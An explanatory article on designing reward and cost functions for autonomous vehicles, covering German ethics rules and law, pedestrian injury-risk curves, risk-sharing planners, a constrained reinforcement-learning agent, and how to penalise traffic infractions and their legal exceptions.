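# Penalty functions for autonomous driving: ranking human life, property damage and traffic infractions in a learned objective

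## What a penalty function is and which priorities it must express

A penalty function assigns a number to each unwanted event a self-driving vehicle might cause, such as an injury, a dented door or a crossed solid line. Engineers must supply these numbers when software works out how to drive by optimisation, because the software compares possible behaviours numerically. The numbers determine how injuries, property damage and traffic infractions weigh against one another, and how much of each the vehicle will risk to reach its destination.

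Most people would readily rank human life above property and property above traffic rules. The ranking is hard for a vehicle to apply because the outcomes of its actions are rarely certain. On an ordinary street, it almost always chooses among several manoeuvres, including standing still, each with a tiny chance of killing someone and a somewhat larger chance of causing minor damage.

### The parts of a learned objective

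In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It acts in short time steps, perhaps ten a second. The *state* is the situation at one step: the vehicle's position and speed, the positions of other road users, and the colour of the traffic light. A real vehicle never has the full state, only what its sensors detect. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as applying a steering angle and a braking force. The *policy* maps what the agent observes to an action. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it slightly more generally, as a mapping from each state to a probability for every available action, so that an agent may sometimes brake and sometimes steer in the same situation.

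After each step the *reward function* gives the agent a number, which depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. A *penalty* is a negative reward. Suppose, with invented values, that a metre of progress earns 1 point and a scrape costs 50. A drive of 200 metres with one scrape then has a *return* of 150, the return being the sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

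Here s₁ is the state at the first step, a₁ the action at that step, and T the step at which the drive ends.

Designers often *discount* this sum, so that a reward counts for less the further ahead it lies. They pick a discount factor γ a little below 1 and multiply a reward k steps in the future by γ to the power k. This keeps the sum finite on long tasks and tends to make learning easier, but it also affects the ranking of harms. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a collision penalty ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one thirty seconds away for about 5 per cent. When a little progress now leads to a crash later, the agent weighs that progress against the reduced penalty rather than the one the designer set.

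The outcome of a drive is uncertain, so the agent maximises the *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 50 lowers the expected return by 5, as much as a certain penalty of 5 does. Most disputes about ranking harms in an objective stem from this equivalence.

Many vehicles choose their path with a planner instead, a program that generates candidate paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. Its *cost function* is a reward function with the sign reversed, so a reward of −50 is a cost of 50, and minimising total cost selects the same behaviour as maximising total reward. Knox and colleagues therefore treat designing the two as one problem. But a planner evaluates its cost function on the road, at every decision, whereas a typical learned policy needs the reward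 function only during training.

### Where the order of life over property comes from

The ranking has an official source in Germany, the twenty rules of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The federal transport minister appointed the commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. Rule 7 covers hazardous situations that prove unavoidable despite every technical precaution. It gives top priority to protecting human life and requires designers to program the vehicle to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. A later passage ranks protecting highly developed animals above preventing simple property damage, once injury to people has been ruled out.

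The commission itself had doubts about such a general rule. Property damage can include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which could injure people. To minimise injury consistently, a vehicle would have to forecast such consequences, which the commission thought was beyond the technology of the day. It adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a feasible and plausible solution with the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases to one that nobody could yet build.

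These rules were first published as non-binding recommendations for industry, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published*. In August 2017 the federal government adopted an action plan to implement them, as the same firm reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Much of Rule 7 became statute in July 2021, when the Autonomous Driving Act took effect and added § 1e to the Road Traffic Act. § 1e requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of those interests, with human life highest. If every option would harm human life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. The act leaves open whether a vehicle may sacrifice one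 person to save several, which is why *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a law article on the act, refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022, version of May 2026), gives more operational detail. To avoid collisions, § 3(8) requires the vehicle to detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected in line with § 1e, and carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result. This nearly describes a planner with a cost function. The only figure in § 3(8) is the braking rate that the vehicle must assume other moving vehicles can reach, up to ten metres per second squared. The manufacturer has to decide how much a given risk to property weighs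 against a given risk to a person.

In September 2020, the European Commission published twenty recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles, written by an independent expert group (European Transport Safety Council, *Ethics of automated vehicles*, 2020). According to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), one of them is that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. An objective that only counts deaths cannot express that condition, because a cyclist's death and a passenger's death reduce the return by the same amount.

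All these texts rank outcomes without assigning numbers to the ranks. They are clearest about conflicts in which some harm has become unavoidable, which are rare on the road. Rule 7 covers such conflicts, but it is far from obvious that a difference of one in a hundred million in the chance of a death counts as one. For risk in general, the Ethics Commission held that a state should license automated vehicles only if they promise less harm than human driving, in which case residual risks that technology cannot remove are no bar. The ordinance sets a similar baseline for a vehicle's operating area, where the vehicle must not endanger life and limb considerably beyond the general risk of local traffic. These tests apply to a fleet or a district over months, so they give an engineer little help with a single manoeuvre.

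Rule 7 does not mention traffic rules. § 1a of the Road Traffic Act, reprinted in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, requires a highly or fully automated system to be capable of obeying the rules addressed to drivers, but it does not rank that duty against the protection of people or property. A designer who ranks infractions third is therefore extending the official ranking. The extension is natural, but it should not be attributed to the commission.

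### A van in the lane

For example, a delivery van might stop and block the lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line. The automated vehicle behind it can wait until the van leaves (WAIT), drive round the van over the solid line (CROSS), or squeeze past inside its own lane with a few centimetres to spare (SQUEEZE). The figures in the table are invented.

| Action | Chance of a death | Chance of property damage | Infractions | Delay |
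|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0 | yes |
| CROSS | 2 in 100 million | 0.0002 | 1 | no |
| SQUEEZE | 1.5 in 100 million | 0.02 | 0 | no |

Waiting carries some risk because another driver may hit the stationary vehicle. Crossing risks a head-on collision with oncoming traffic. Squeezing past mainly risks damage to wing mirrors, though someone might step out from in front of the van. The infraction column counts one breach of a rule, regardless of any exceptions the law may allow.

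The chances of a death are tiny, but similar to those in everyday driving. Koopman and Widen cite a rate of about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. At the American rate, waiting behind the van is about as dangerous as three-quarters of a mile of average driving, and crossing the line is about as dangerous as a mile and a half.

If a large fleet met this van 100 million times and every vehicle waited, the expected toll would be one death and 10,000 cases of damage. If every vehicle crossed, it would be two deaths, 20,000 cases of damage and 100 million infractions. If every vehicle squeezed past, it would be between one and two deaths and two million cases of damage, with no infractions. For a single vehicle meeting the van once, by far the most likely result of each action is that nobody is harmed.

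Deciding what the vehicle should do at this van is easier than choosing an objective that would lead it to do so. A designer can easily find penalty values that produce the preferred answer here, but the same values apply on every other street, and the designer has to be able to defend the resulting behavior there too.

### Progress, the aim that the ranking omits

Ranking life, property and traffic rules gives the vehicle no reason to drive. Without the delay column, WAIT is the best option in the table because it has the lowest chance of a death, has the lowest chance of damage and breaks no rule. An objective made up only of penalties reaches its best possible value when nothing happens, so an agent that optimises it well will learn to stay parked, or to stop as soon as it safely can.

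Every usable objective therefore includes a fourth aim, progress towards the destination, which is weighed against all the penalties. Knox and colleagues list progress and time spent driving, alongside collisions and obedience to the law, among the attributes a driving objective must combine. The official texts also leave room for this aim. The Ethics Commission's first rule names greater mobility, after improved safety, as a purpose of automated driving, and its report also states, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." That sentence is about people who want to take the wheel back from a safer machine, so it doesn't settle how a vehicle should choose a manoeuvre, but it shows that the commission did not think safety overrides everything else in every context. The German ordinance protects the "Leichtigkeit" of traffic, its easy flow, in the same clause as its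 safety.

Progress is hard to rank. If it ranks below traffic rules, the vehicle seems to have to wait behind a stopped van for as long as the van stays there, even all afternoon. If it ranks any higher, convenience seems to come before someone's safety. Human drivers decide case by case, and few could state the rule they follow, but a designer has to write one down.

### A wrong objective, and a policy that misses a right one

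Suppose a trained agent habitually squeezes past vans and scrapes about one in fifty. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the objective or the policy is at fault. The designer may have made the penalty for damage so small, compared with the reward for progress, that squeezing past has the highest expected return of the three actions. In that case the agent has learned its task perfectly and the objective is at fault. But waiting may have the higher expected return, and the agent may squeeze past because training stopped too early, the simulated vans were narrower than real ones, or it gets a wrong estimate of the gap from its cameras. Then the objective may be sound, and the policy fails to optimise it.

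In principle, the two faults can be separated by comparing the expected return of the unwanted behaviour with that of the preferred behaviour. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the objective needs correcting, and more training will only make matters worse, because, as Knox and colleagues argue, a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. If the unwanted behaviour scores lower, the remedy is better training or better sensors. An agent that follows an excellent policy under an excellent objective will still, very rarely, kill someone, so a crash by itself proves neither fault.

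The comparison is hard to make for deaths because they are so rare. Designers usually estimate expected return by averaging over many simulated drives. If the chance of a death is 2 in 100 million per crossing, a million simulated crossings will include no deaths about 98 times in 100, and the estimate will then be the same whether the penalty for a death is a thousand points or a billion. The agent learns from the same kind of sample, so even a very large penalty cannot shape its policy if no deaths occur in training. Designers therefore have to make crashes more frequent in the simulator or penalise a more common event that precedes them, such as a near miss.

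Faulty objectives are common, at least in published research. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that the objectives in 13 of them rewarded or penalised how the car drove as well as the results. One objective penalised changing lanes, which discourages an agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The same penalty would count against going round the van, whether or not doing so was dangerous. The sample consists of academic papers from before 2022, so it is weak evidence of what companies now run on the road.

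The same review describes designers watching how a trained agent drives and adjusting the reward function until it drives better, a habit that confuses the two faults. A designer might respond to the agent that scrapes vans by multiplying the penalty for damage by ten. The scraping may well stop, even if the real cause was too little training. But the objective will now penalize damage to a wing mirror ten times as heavily as the designer thinks it should, including in every later situation where damage to property must be weighed against a risk to a person.

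## Measuring harm to people and damage to property

A simulator records positions, speeds and contacts. Before a designer can rank life above property, someone has to decide which of these records count as harm to a person, which count as damage to property, and how much of each has occurred. The van example skipped this step by stating the chances of a death and of damage directly. With a poor measure, an objective that ranks people far above property can still make the vehicle drive its passengers into a wall to avoid brushing a pedestrian's sleeve. This could happen if the measure counted any contact with a pedestrian as harm to a person but counted the crash only as property damage.

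### Four measures of a collision

The crudest measure is a flag that is 1 if the vehicle touches anything and 0 otherwise. Simulators supply it readily, and it requires no judgement about severity. But it cannot rank people above property, because a folded wing mirror and a dead cyclist both count as 1. It also gives the vehicle no incentive to brake once a collision is unavoidable, since the penalty is the same at any impact speed.

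A designer can instead set the penalty by the class of object hit, with a large penalty for a pedestrian, a smaller one for another vehicle and the smallest for a bollard. This method comes closest to the wording of the German rules, which rank people, animals and things. But the penalty then doesn't depend on how hard the autonomous vehicle hits the object.

A vehicle of mass m travelling at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv², so doubling the speed quadruples the energy that a crash can release. In *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) observe that research on driving decisions usually estimates how likely a collision is but often overlooks how severe it would be. They trained an agent for motorways with a reward that took account of the weights of surrounding vehicles, and evaluated it partly by the potential collision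 energy in its near misses. Energy is an attractive measure because it is purely physical, and one of the rulebooks described later ranks collisions by it. But a car at 50 km/h has the same kinetic energy whether it is about to hit a haystack or a child, so kinetic energy alone can't distinguish harm to people from damage to property.

The remaining measure is the estimated probability that a collision seriously injures or kills someone. It accounts for the speed of the impact and who is exposed to it, and it is the only one of the four measures that directly describes harm to a person. But it depends on crash data, which are less settled than the physics.

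### From impact speed to the chance of injury

Researchers usually fit crash data with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h, a shifts the curve towards higher or lower speeds, and b sets how steeply it rises. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, start from a pedestrian fatality curve with a = −6.9 and b = 0.090. It is based on 490 German crashes from 1999 to 2007 in which the front of a car struck a pedestrian aged 15 or over, and 36 of those pedestrians died.

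At 30 km/h, a + bv is −6.9 + 2.7 = −4.2, so the probability of death, P, is 1 / (1 + e^4.2), or about 1.5 per cent. At 50 km/h, the sum is −2.4 and P is about 8.3 per cent. The probability of death is more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, although the energy is less than three times as high. If a designer sets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 1,000 points times P, the penalty is 83 points at 50 km/h and 15 points at 30 km/h, so an agent that can no longer stop in time still reduces its penalty by braking.

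Published curves relating impact speed to a pedestrian's risk of death differ a good deal. According to Rosén and Sander, older studies put the risk at 50 km/h between 40 and 90 per cent, largely because their data contained too many severe crashes. *Logistic regression analysis of pedestrian casualty risk in passenger vehicle collisions*, which covers 104 Chinese cases, gives 26 per cent at the same speed. Modellers can also choose the shape of the curve. In *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared*, Martin and Wu (2017) fitted French data better by using the square of the speed, which is proportional to the energy of the impact.

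The definition of harm matters at least as much. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes and published separate formulas for death and for injuries that are serious or worse. For an average pedestrian and an average vehicle, their formulas give these risks:

| Impact speed | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|
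| 30 km/h | 16% | 0.8% |
| 50 km/h | 55% | 8% |

An objective that penalises only deaths gives an impact at 30 km/h about a tenth of the penalty of one at 50 km/h. If it also penalises serious injuries, the slower impact gets nearly a third of the penalty of the faster one.

The front of the vehicle also affects the risk of injury. At 56 km/h, Monfort and Mueller estimate a 52 per cent chance of serious injury from a car of typical height and 90 per cent from a typical pickup truck. Using the same risk curve in both vehicles' objectives will misstate the danger of at least one. Neither the German nor the American sample includes young children, so a designer has to extrapolate the risk to a young child who runs into the road.

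### Hard cases for the class of the object

The table applies the measures to three collisions of a car weighing 1,500 kg. The injury figures come from the American formula.

| Collision | Flag | Class | Kinetic energy | Serious injury to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 5 km/h | 1 | person | 1.4 kJ | 2% |
| Pedestrian at 50 km/h | 1 | person | 145 kJ | 55% |
| Wall at 50 km/h | 1 | object | 145 kJ | none |

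The 2 per cent is probably too high for a light touch, because the formula is based on police-recorded crashes, and many people who are only nudged by a car never call the police. Even so, a penalty based on class treats the first two collisions as equally bad.

The wall is the more dangerous error. It belongs to the class of objects, but the people in the car may die. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate harm from the change in speed that each party undergoes. For party A in a collision with party B it is

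Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where the m's are masses, the v's are speeds, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. When the car hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. A wall can stand in the same formula as an object of enormous mass, and then the car's speed changes by the full 50 km/h. The passengers are in far more danger from the wall than from the pedestrian.

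Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 10 points for any contact with a person and 1 point for any contact with an object. If the car can only touch a pedestrian at walking pace or hit a wall at 50 km/h, this objective favours the wall. That choice risks killing someone in the car to avoid what would probably be a bruise, even though the designer may believe the objective ranks life above property, as Rule 7 of the German Ethics Commission requires. A penalty for hitting an object therefore has to include the likely injuries to everyone in the vehicle.

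Recognition errors can also make a planner apply the wrong penalty. If a camera system labels a crouching child as a plastic bag, a planner that relies on the label assigns the child the penalty for hitting a bag. Suppose the system gives a probability of 90 per cent to a bag and 10 per cent to a child, and the penalties for hitting them are 1 and 1,000. Using only the more likely label gives a penalty of 1. Weighting both penalties by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101, so the planner has a good reason to slow down.

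When a policy is trained in simulation, recognition errors enter through the agent's observations. The simulator records what each object really is, so it can apply the correct penalty even when the agent receives a wrong label. The agent can therefore learn to slow down for objects whose labels are uncertain, provided that its training includes realistic recognition errors rather than perfect labels.

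### Separate terms for injury and damage

Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave injury and damage separate terms in one reward function:

R = λ₁ R_injury + λ₂ R_passenger + λ₃ R_damage + λ₄ R_efficiency

The injury term penalises a collision according to its speed and the vulnerability of whatever the vehicle hits, using the French fatality research by Martin and Wu. The damage term grows with the severity of the impact, estimated from its speed and angle. The efficiency term gives a small reward for progress along the route.

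The passenger term penalises only sharp acceleration, harsh braking and extreme steering. These may hurt passengers, but a crash into a wall hurts them far more. The injury term depends on the vulnerability of the object hit, so the reward function, as described, does not clearly account for a passenger's death in a crash with something solid.

Vakili and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future return of each available action. The agent chose among nine combinations of steering, braking and accelerating. It faced a junction with a broken traffic light, a cyclist who swerves into the lane, and a child who runs out after a ball. When a collision at the junction was unavoidable, the agent often took a side impact with another vehicle rather than hit a pedestrian or cyclist. In the cyclist and child scenarios, it did not prevent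 every collision, but it reduced the speed of those that occurred.

The separate terms should produce this behaviour. Injury and damage both increase with speed, so the two terms mostly favour the same braking, but they favour different actions when the vehicle can choose what to hit. The evidence is thin, though. The paper describes its results in words, without collision counts, so a reader cannot tell how large the improvement was. It also does not publish the four weights, which the designers tuned by hand, so a reader cannot tell how many dented doors the agent treats as equal to a serious injury.

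Vakili and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation assumed perfect detection of pedestrians, their injury model was approximate, and their reward function did not encode traffic law. They note that the agent sometimes braked so abruptly that a following car might have hit it, and that it might stop in the middle of a junction, where human drivers would not expect it to. An objective that penalizes only the agent's own collisions would omit a collision the agent causes between two other vehicles.

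### Total risk and the person worst off

Even with a perfect estimate of injury, designers still have to decide whose injuries count and how to combine the risks to several people. At the van, waiting puts the vehicle's own passengers and the driver behind at risk, while squeezing past endangers anyone who steps out. The single column for the chance of a death does not show who bears the risk in each case.

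The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, which also appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, calculates a separate risk for each road user. At every time step it generates many possible trajectories. For each trajectory and each person it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm H that the collision would cause:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Another logistic curve estimates the probability of a serious or worse injury from the change in speed and the part of the vehicle that is struck. The coefficients come from American crash data, with one model for people protected by a vehicle and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The planner considers a trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no better one exists. Among the acceptable trajectories, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility.

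H leaves out property damage because Geisslinger and colleagues hold that personal injury must clearly take priority. No amount of property damage can therefore outweigh harm to a person, but property damage also has no influence when two options are equally safe for people. At the van, the one-in-fifty chance of a scraped mirror would add nothing to the risk term, so the planner would avoid the narrow gap only for some other reason.

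The risk cost combines four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to all road users. For a fixed group of people, minimising it also minimises total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, J_M concerns the person who could be harmed most, and J_R reduces the weight of people responsible for the danger. The designer chooses the weights w.

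In an invented example, the vehicle overtakes a cyclist on a road with a wall on the far side. It can pass near the cyclist, near the wall, or midway between them at higher speed. Each risk is the chance of serious injury, in hundred-millionths.

| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Near the wall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
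| Midway, faster | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Total risk is lowest when the vehicle passes close to the cyclist, who then bears five-sixths of it. A rule that minimises the highest individual risk moves the vehicle nearer the wall. The argument for minimising total risk is that it prevents the most injuries over many drives. Against that, the cyclist gains nothing from the overtaking and did not agree to bear most of its danger. Koopman and Widen's objection to net risk, that a fall in total harm can conceal a rise for one group, also supports minimising the highest individual risk.

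The equality term can itself lead to a worse choice. With equal weights on the average risk and the difference in risk, passing near the cyclist has a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while passing midway at speed has a penalty of 6 + 0 = 6. The faster option therefore gets the lower penalty, although it is more dangerous for both people. A designer who wants to protect the cyclist does better to limit or penalise the highest risk, because it never falls when everyone's risk rises.

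The planner's own worst-off term, J_M, uses harm, whereas the table uses risk. J_M is the greatest harm H that anyone could suffer on the trajectory, raised to a power of at least 1, and does not include the probability of the collision. A one-in-a-million chance of a severe head-on crash therefore adds as much to J_M as a one-in-ten chance. The term favors slowing down near people, but in the van example it would also heavily penalize crossing the line, even if the road ahead were almost certainly clear.

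The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk to a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule, but never reduces that weight to zero. As printed, the formula divides J_B, but not J_R, by the number of road users. An implementation should divide both by the same number, because otherwise greater danger to the rule-breaker could lower the value of the cost function. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose a different basis, in which road users' moral claims on the vehicle's behaviour vary in strength.

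Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, against a selfish version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. They ran 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The ethical version put pedestrians and cyclists at significantly lower risk than the selfish one, with little added risk to the vehicle. But in the simulated accidents, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both. The researchers attribute this partly to inaccurate risk modelling and partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react, so the experiment left out the responsibility term.

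All these risks are calculated from the automated vehicle's perspective. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that minimising risk from this perspective may increase it from others' perspectives, and reports experiments in which the two risks generally differed.

### Training an agent with a separate risk cost

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a reinforcement learning agent called EthicAR using this planner's harm formula and three of its four risk terms, leaving out responsibility. The agent chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them. Conventional control software then computes a smooth path and follows it.

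The reward function covers speed, progress and smoothness, plus a final reward when the drive ends. The car earns 25 points for arriving, but loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. The penalty for killing a pedestrian is therefore the same as for running onto an empty verge, and the penalty for touching a cyclist at walking pace is larger than for a fatal head-on crash between two cars. Property damage has no separate penalty, because the 10 points for hitting a vehicle cover both the damage to it and the harm to the people inside.

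The relative difference between the penalties for hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian, too, is smaller than it looks, because a crash ends the drive and the agent also loses the 25 points for arriving. Hitting a vehicle leaves the agent 35 points below a successful drive and hitting a pedestrian leaves it 40 points below, a ratio of 7 to 8.

The separate risk cost accounts for severity, which these rewards do not. It rises with the change in speed and depends on the masses involved. It applies before any collision, so the agent can learn from dangerous situations as well as from rare crashes. Li and Okhrin trained the agent to maximise its expected return while keeping the expected total of this cost below a limit η. The training method multiplies any excess over the limit by a factor λ and subtracts the result from the return, raising λ while the agent is over the limit. The cost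 covers everyone's risk in the ethical mode and only the agent's own in the selfish mode.

Most moments of driving have a risk cost close to zero, so the agent learns little from them. Li and Okhrin therefore made it revisit the moments when its predictions of reward or cost were most wrong. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks, with a cost limit of 0.6 in the last two rows.

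| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to own vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on own risk only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Risk to others falls from 0.398 to 0.071. Nearly three-quarters of that fall appears by the second row, where the risk cost is an ordinary penalty, and the limit and the revised training account for the rest. In one test scene with a cyclist ahead and dense oncoming traffic, the agent without a risk cost tried to overtake the cyclist through a narrow gap, while EthicAR in its ethical mode stayed behind.

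Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the vehicle itself. Their figures support this at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish agent has the lower risk to itself, 0.025 against 0.031. They also report that tighter limits reduce risk to others in both modes, but for the selfish agent that risk rises from 0.119 to 0.157 as the limit falls from 1.0 to 0.75, before dropping to 0.099. The results also vary widely. The lowest average risk to others, 0.071, has a standard deviation of 0.074.

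If 0.071 were a real probability, it would mean a 7 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone, which is far higher than in ordinary driving. The method of estimating collisions partly explains this discrepancy. It first checks whether the vehicle's planned outline overlaps another road user's expected outline. If they overlap, it assigns a probability that rises as their centres get closer and reaches 1 when the centres coincide, however uncertain the prediction is. If they do not overlap, it assigns zero. A plan to pass a cyclist with two centimetres to spare therefore counts as zero risk to the cyclist, although a small wobble would cause a collision. Only the worst-off term, which ignores probability, could still penalise this plan.

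## Traffic infractions and their exceptions

Injuries and property damage are bad in themselves, and a designer can at least try to measure them. A traffic infraction often causes neither, but a designer may still want to penalise it, as when a vehicle crosses a solid line on an empty road. To set the size of that penalty, the designer has to decide what it represents.

### What an infraction penalty stands for

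The penalty for a traffic infraction can plausibly be read in three ways. It may represent the value of obeying traffic law for its own sake, the danger to other people that a breach may indicate, or just the fine. Two cases help distinguish these readings. In the first, the vehicle is stopped at a red light at three in the morning and its sensors detect nobody near the junction. In the second, it is waiting beside a solid line behind the delivery van from the earlier example.

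If obedience has value in itself, running a red light is as much a breach at three in the morning as at noon, and crossing the center line deserves the same penalty whether or not anything is coming. A decent argument for this view is that a company runs the same policy in thousands of vehicles, so if it lets them ignore a rule whenever the rule seems pointless, it has in effect changed the law on its own. But the view gives the designer no way to work out how large the penalty should be, for example whether avoiding a crossed line is worth ten seconds of delay or ten minutes.

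If a breach is evidence of danger, the penalty covers risks that the vehicle's own estimate leaves out. Suppose a car approaches on the cross street during one in 50 red lights at this hour, the sensors miss one such car in 1,000, one missed car in ten leads to a collision, and one collision in 100 kills someone. The chance of a death that the estimate leaves out when the vehicle runs the light is then 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100, or 2 in 100 million. This equals the total chance of a death from crossing the line at the van. The penalty for running the light should be this chance multiplied by the penalty for a death, plus amounts calculated the same way for lesser harms.

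The same reasoning may justify having no penalty for crossing the solid line at the van. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake, so the line marks a danger from oncoming traffic. But the chance of a death from crossing, 2 in 100 million, already includes head-on collisions. A further penalty counts the same danger twice if the designer's estimate took the limited visibility into account, but it covers a danger left out of the estimate if the designer considered only vehicles that the sensors had detected.

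If the penalty for an infraction is the fine, its expected size is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An agent trained on the expected fine would stop at red lights with cameras and run the others when it detected nobody. It would also cross the line beside the van unless a police car was near.

This reading is even less helpful when there is no driver to fine. For years, California police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the ticket goes to a driver. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer from July 2026. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit, but the notice carries no fixed fine. Taken literally, the fine for running a red light would have been zero before that date, and a designer still could not look it up afterwards.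 The company could lose its permit, but that probably depends more on a pattern of behaviour across the fleet than on any single breach.

### Whether safety should always rank above traffic rules

Traffic rules exist largely to prevent harm, so it seems perverse to cause harm in order to obey one. If a child runs into the road and the vehicle can avoid her only by crossing a solid line, it should cross the line. The obvious generalisation is that avoiding infractions should always rank below safety.

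Always ranking safety above traffic rules is harder to accept when the difference in safety is tiny. A vehicle waiting at a red light runs a small risk of being hit from behind. Suppose its planner estimates the chance of a death at 1 in 100 million for waiting and 0.9 in 100 million for driving on. If safety always comes first, the vehicle must run the light. But the planner's estimate covers only the people it has detected. If the risk to undetected people adds 2 in 100 million to the figure for driving on, then driving on is nearly three times as dangerous as waiting.

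Predictable rule-following protects people the vehicle has not detected, because they plan their movements expecting vehicles to follow the rules. A cyclist with a green light enters the junction assuming that cross traffic will stop. If vehicles stop only when their sensors detect someone, the cyclist loses this protection when the sensors fail.

Both sides can agree that an injury is worse than an infraction, but they disagree about how far to trust the vehicle's estimate of risk. When the child runs out, the danger is far larger than any plausible error in the estimate, so safety should take priority over the rule against crossing the line. At the red light, the estimated difference in risk is much smaller than the likely error, so the rule is the better guide. Ranking infractions below safety is therefore sound when the difference in risk is large, but unsound when it is very small.

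Obeying the law isn't always the most predictable behaviour, though. Most drivers expect a car to go round a parked van. If it waits behind the van for an hour, impatient drivers may queue behind it, and some will overtake both vehicles at once.

### Writing exceptions into the rule

Traffic laws often include exceptions. The British Highway Code, for instance, lets a driver cross a solid double line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A designer can write this exception into the rule or rely on a trade-off between the infraction penalty and progress.

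Suppose the penalty is 60 points for crossing the line and 1 point for each second of waiting. Collision risk aside, a vehicle that minimizes its total penalty will cross whenever it expects to wait longer than a minute, even where the law forbids it. It will also wait 50 seconds behind a van that it could lawfully pass. A written exception removes the crossing penalty when the legal conditions hold and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

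*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, describes a way to train an agent on rules, called norms, that have exceptions. In the thesis, an agent fails to comply with a norm whenever it does what the norm forbids, but it violates the norm only if no exception overrides the norm.

A program that the thesis calls the judge decides which exceptions apply. The designer gives it a model of each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, with the arguments that party would make. Some arguments attack others, and the norm itself counts as an argument. The judge collects the arguments that fit the current situation, accepts those that nothing attacks, rejects whatever they attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the norm is accepted and the agent has not complied, the judge records a violation.

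In one of the thesis's examples, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception, because taxis have to pick people up. The police model cancels this exception if a nearby car park has free spaces.

| Situation | Complies with the norm? | Exception in force? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car stops on the road | no | no | yes |
| Taxi stops, no parking nearby | no | yes | no |
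| Taxi stops beside a free car park | no | no, cancelled | yes |
| Taxi drives on | yes | makes no difference | no |

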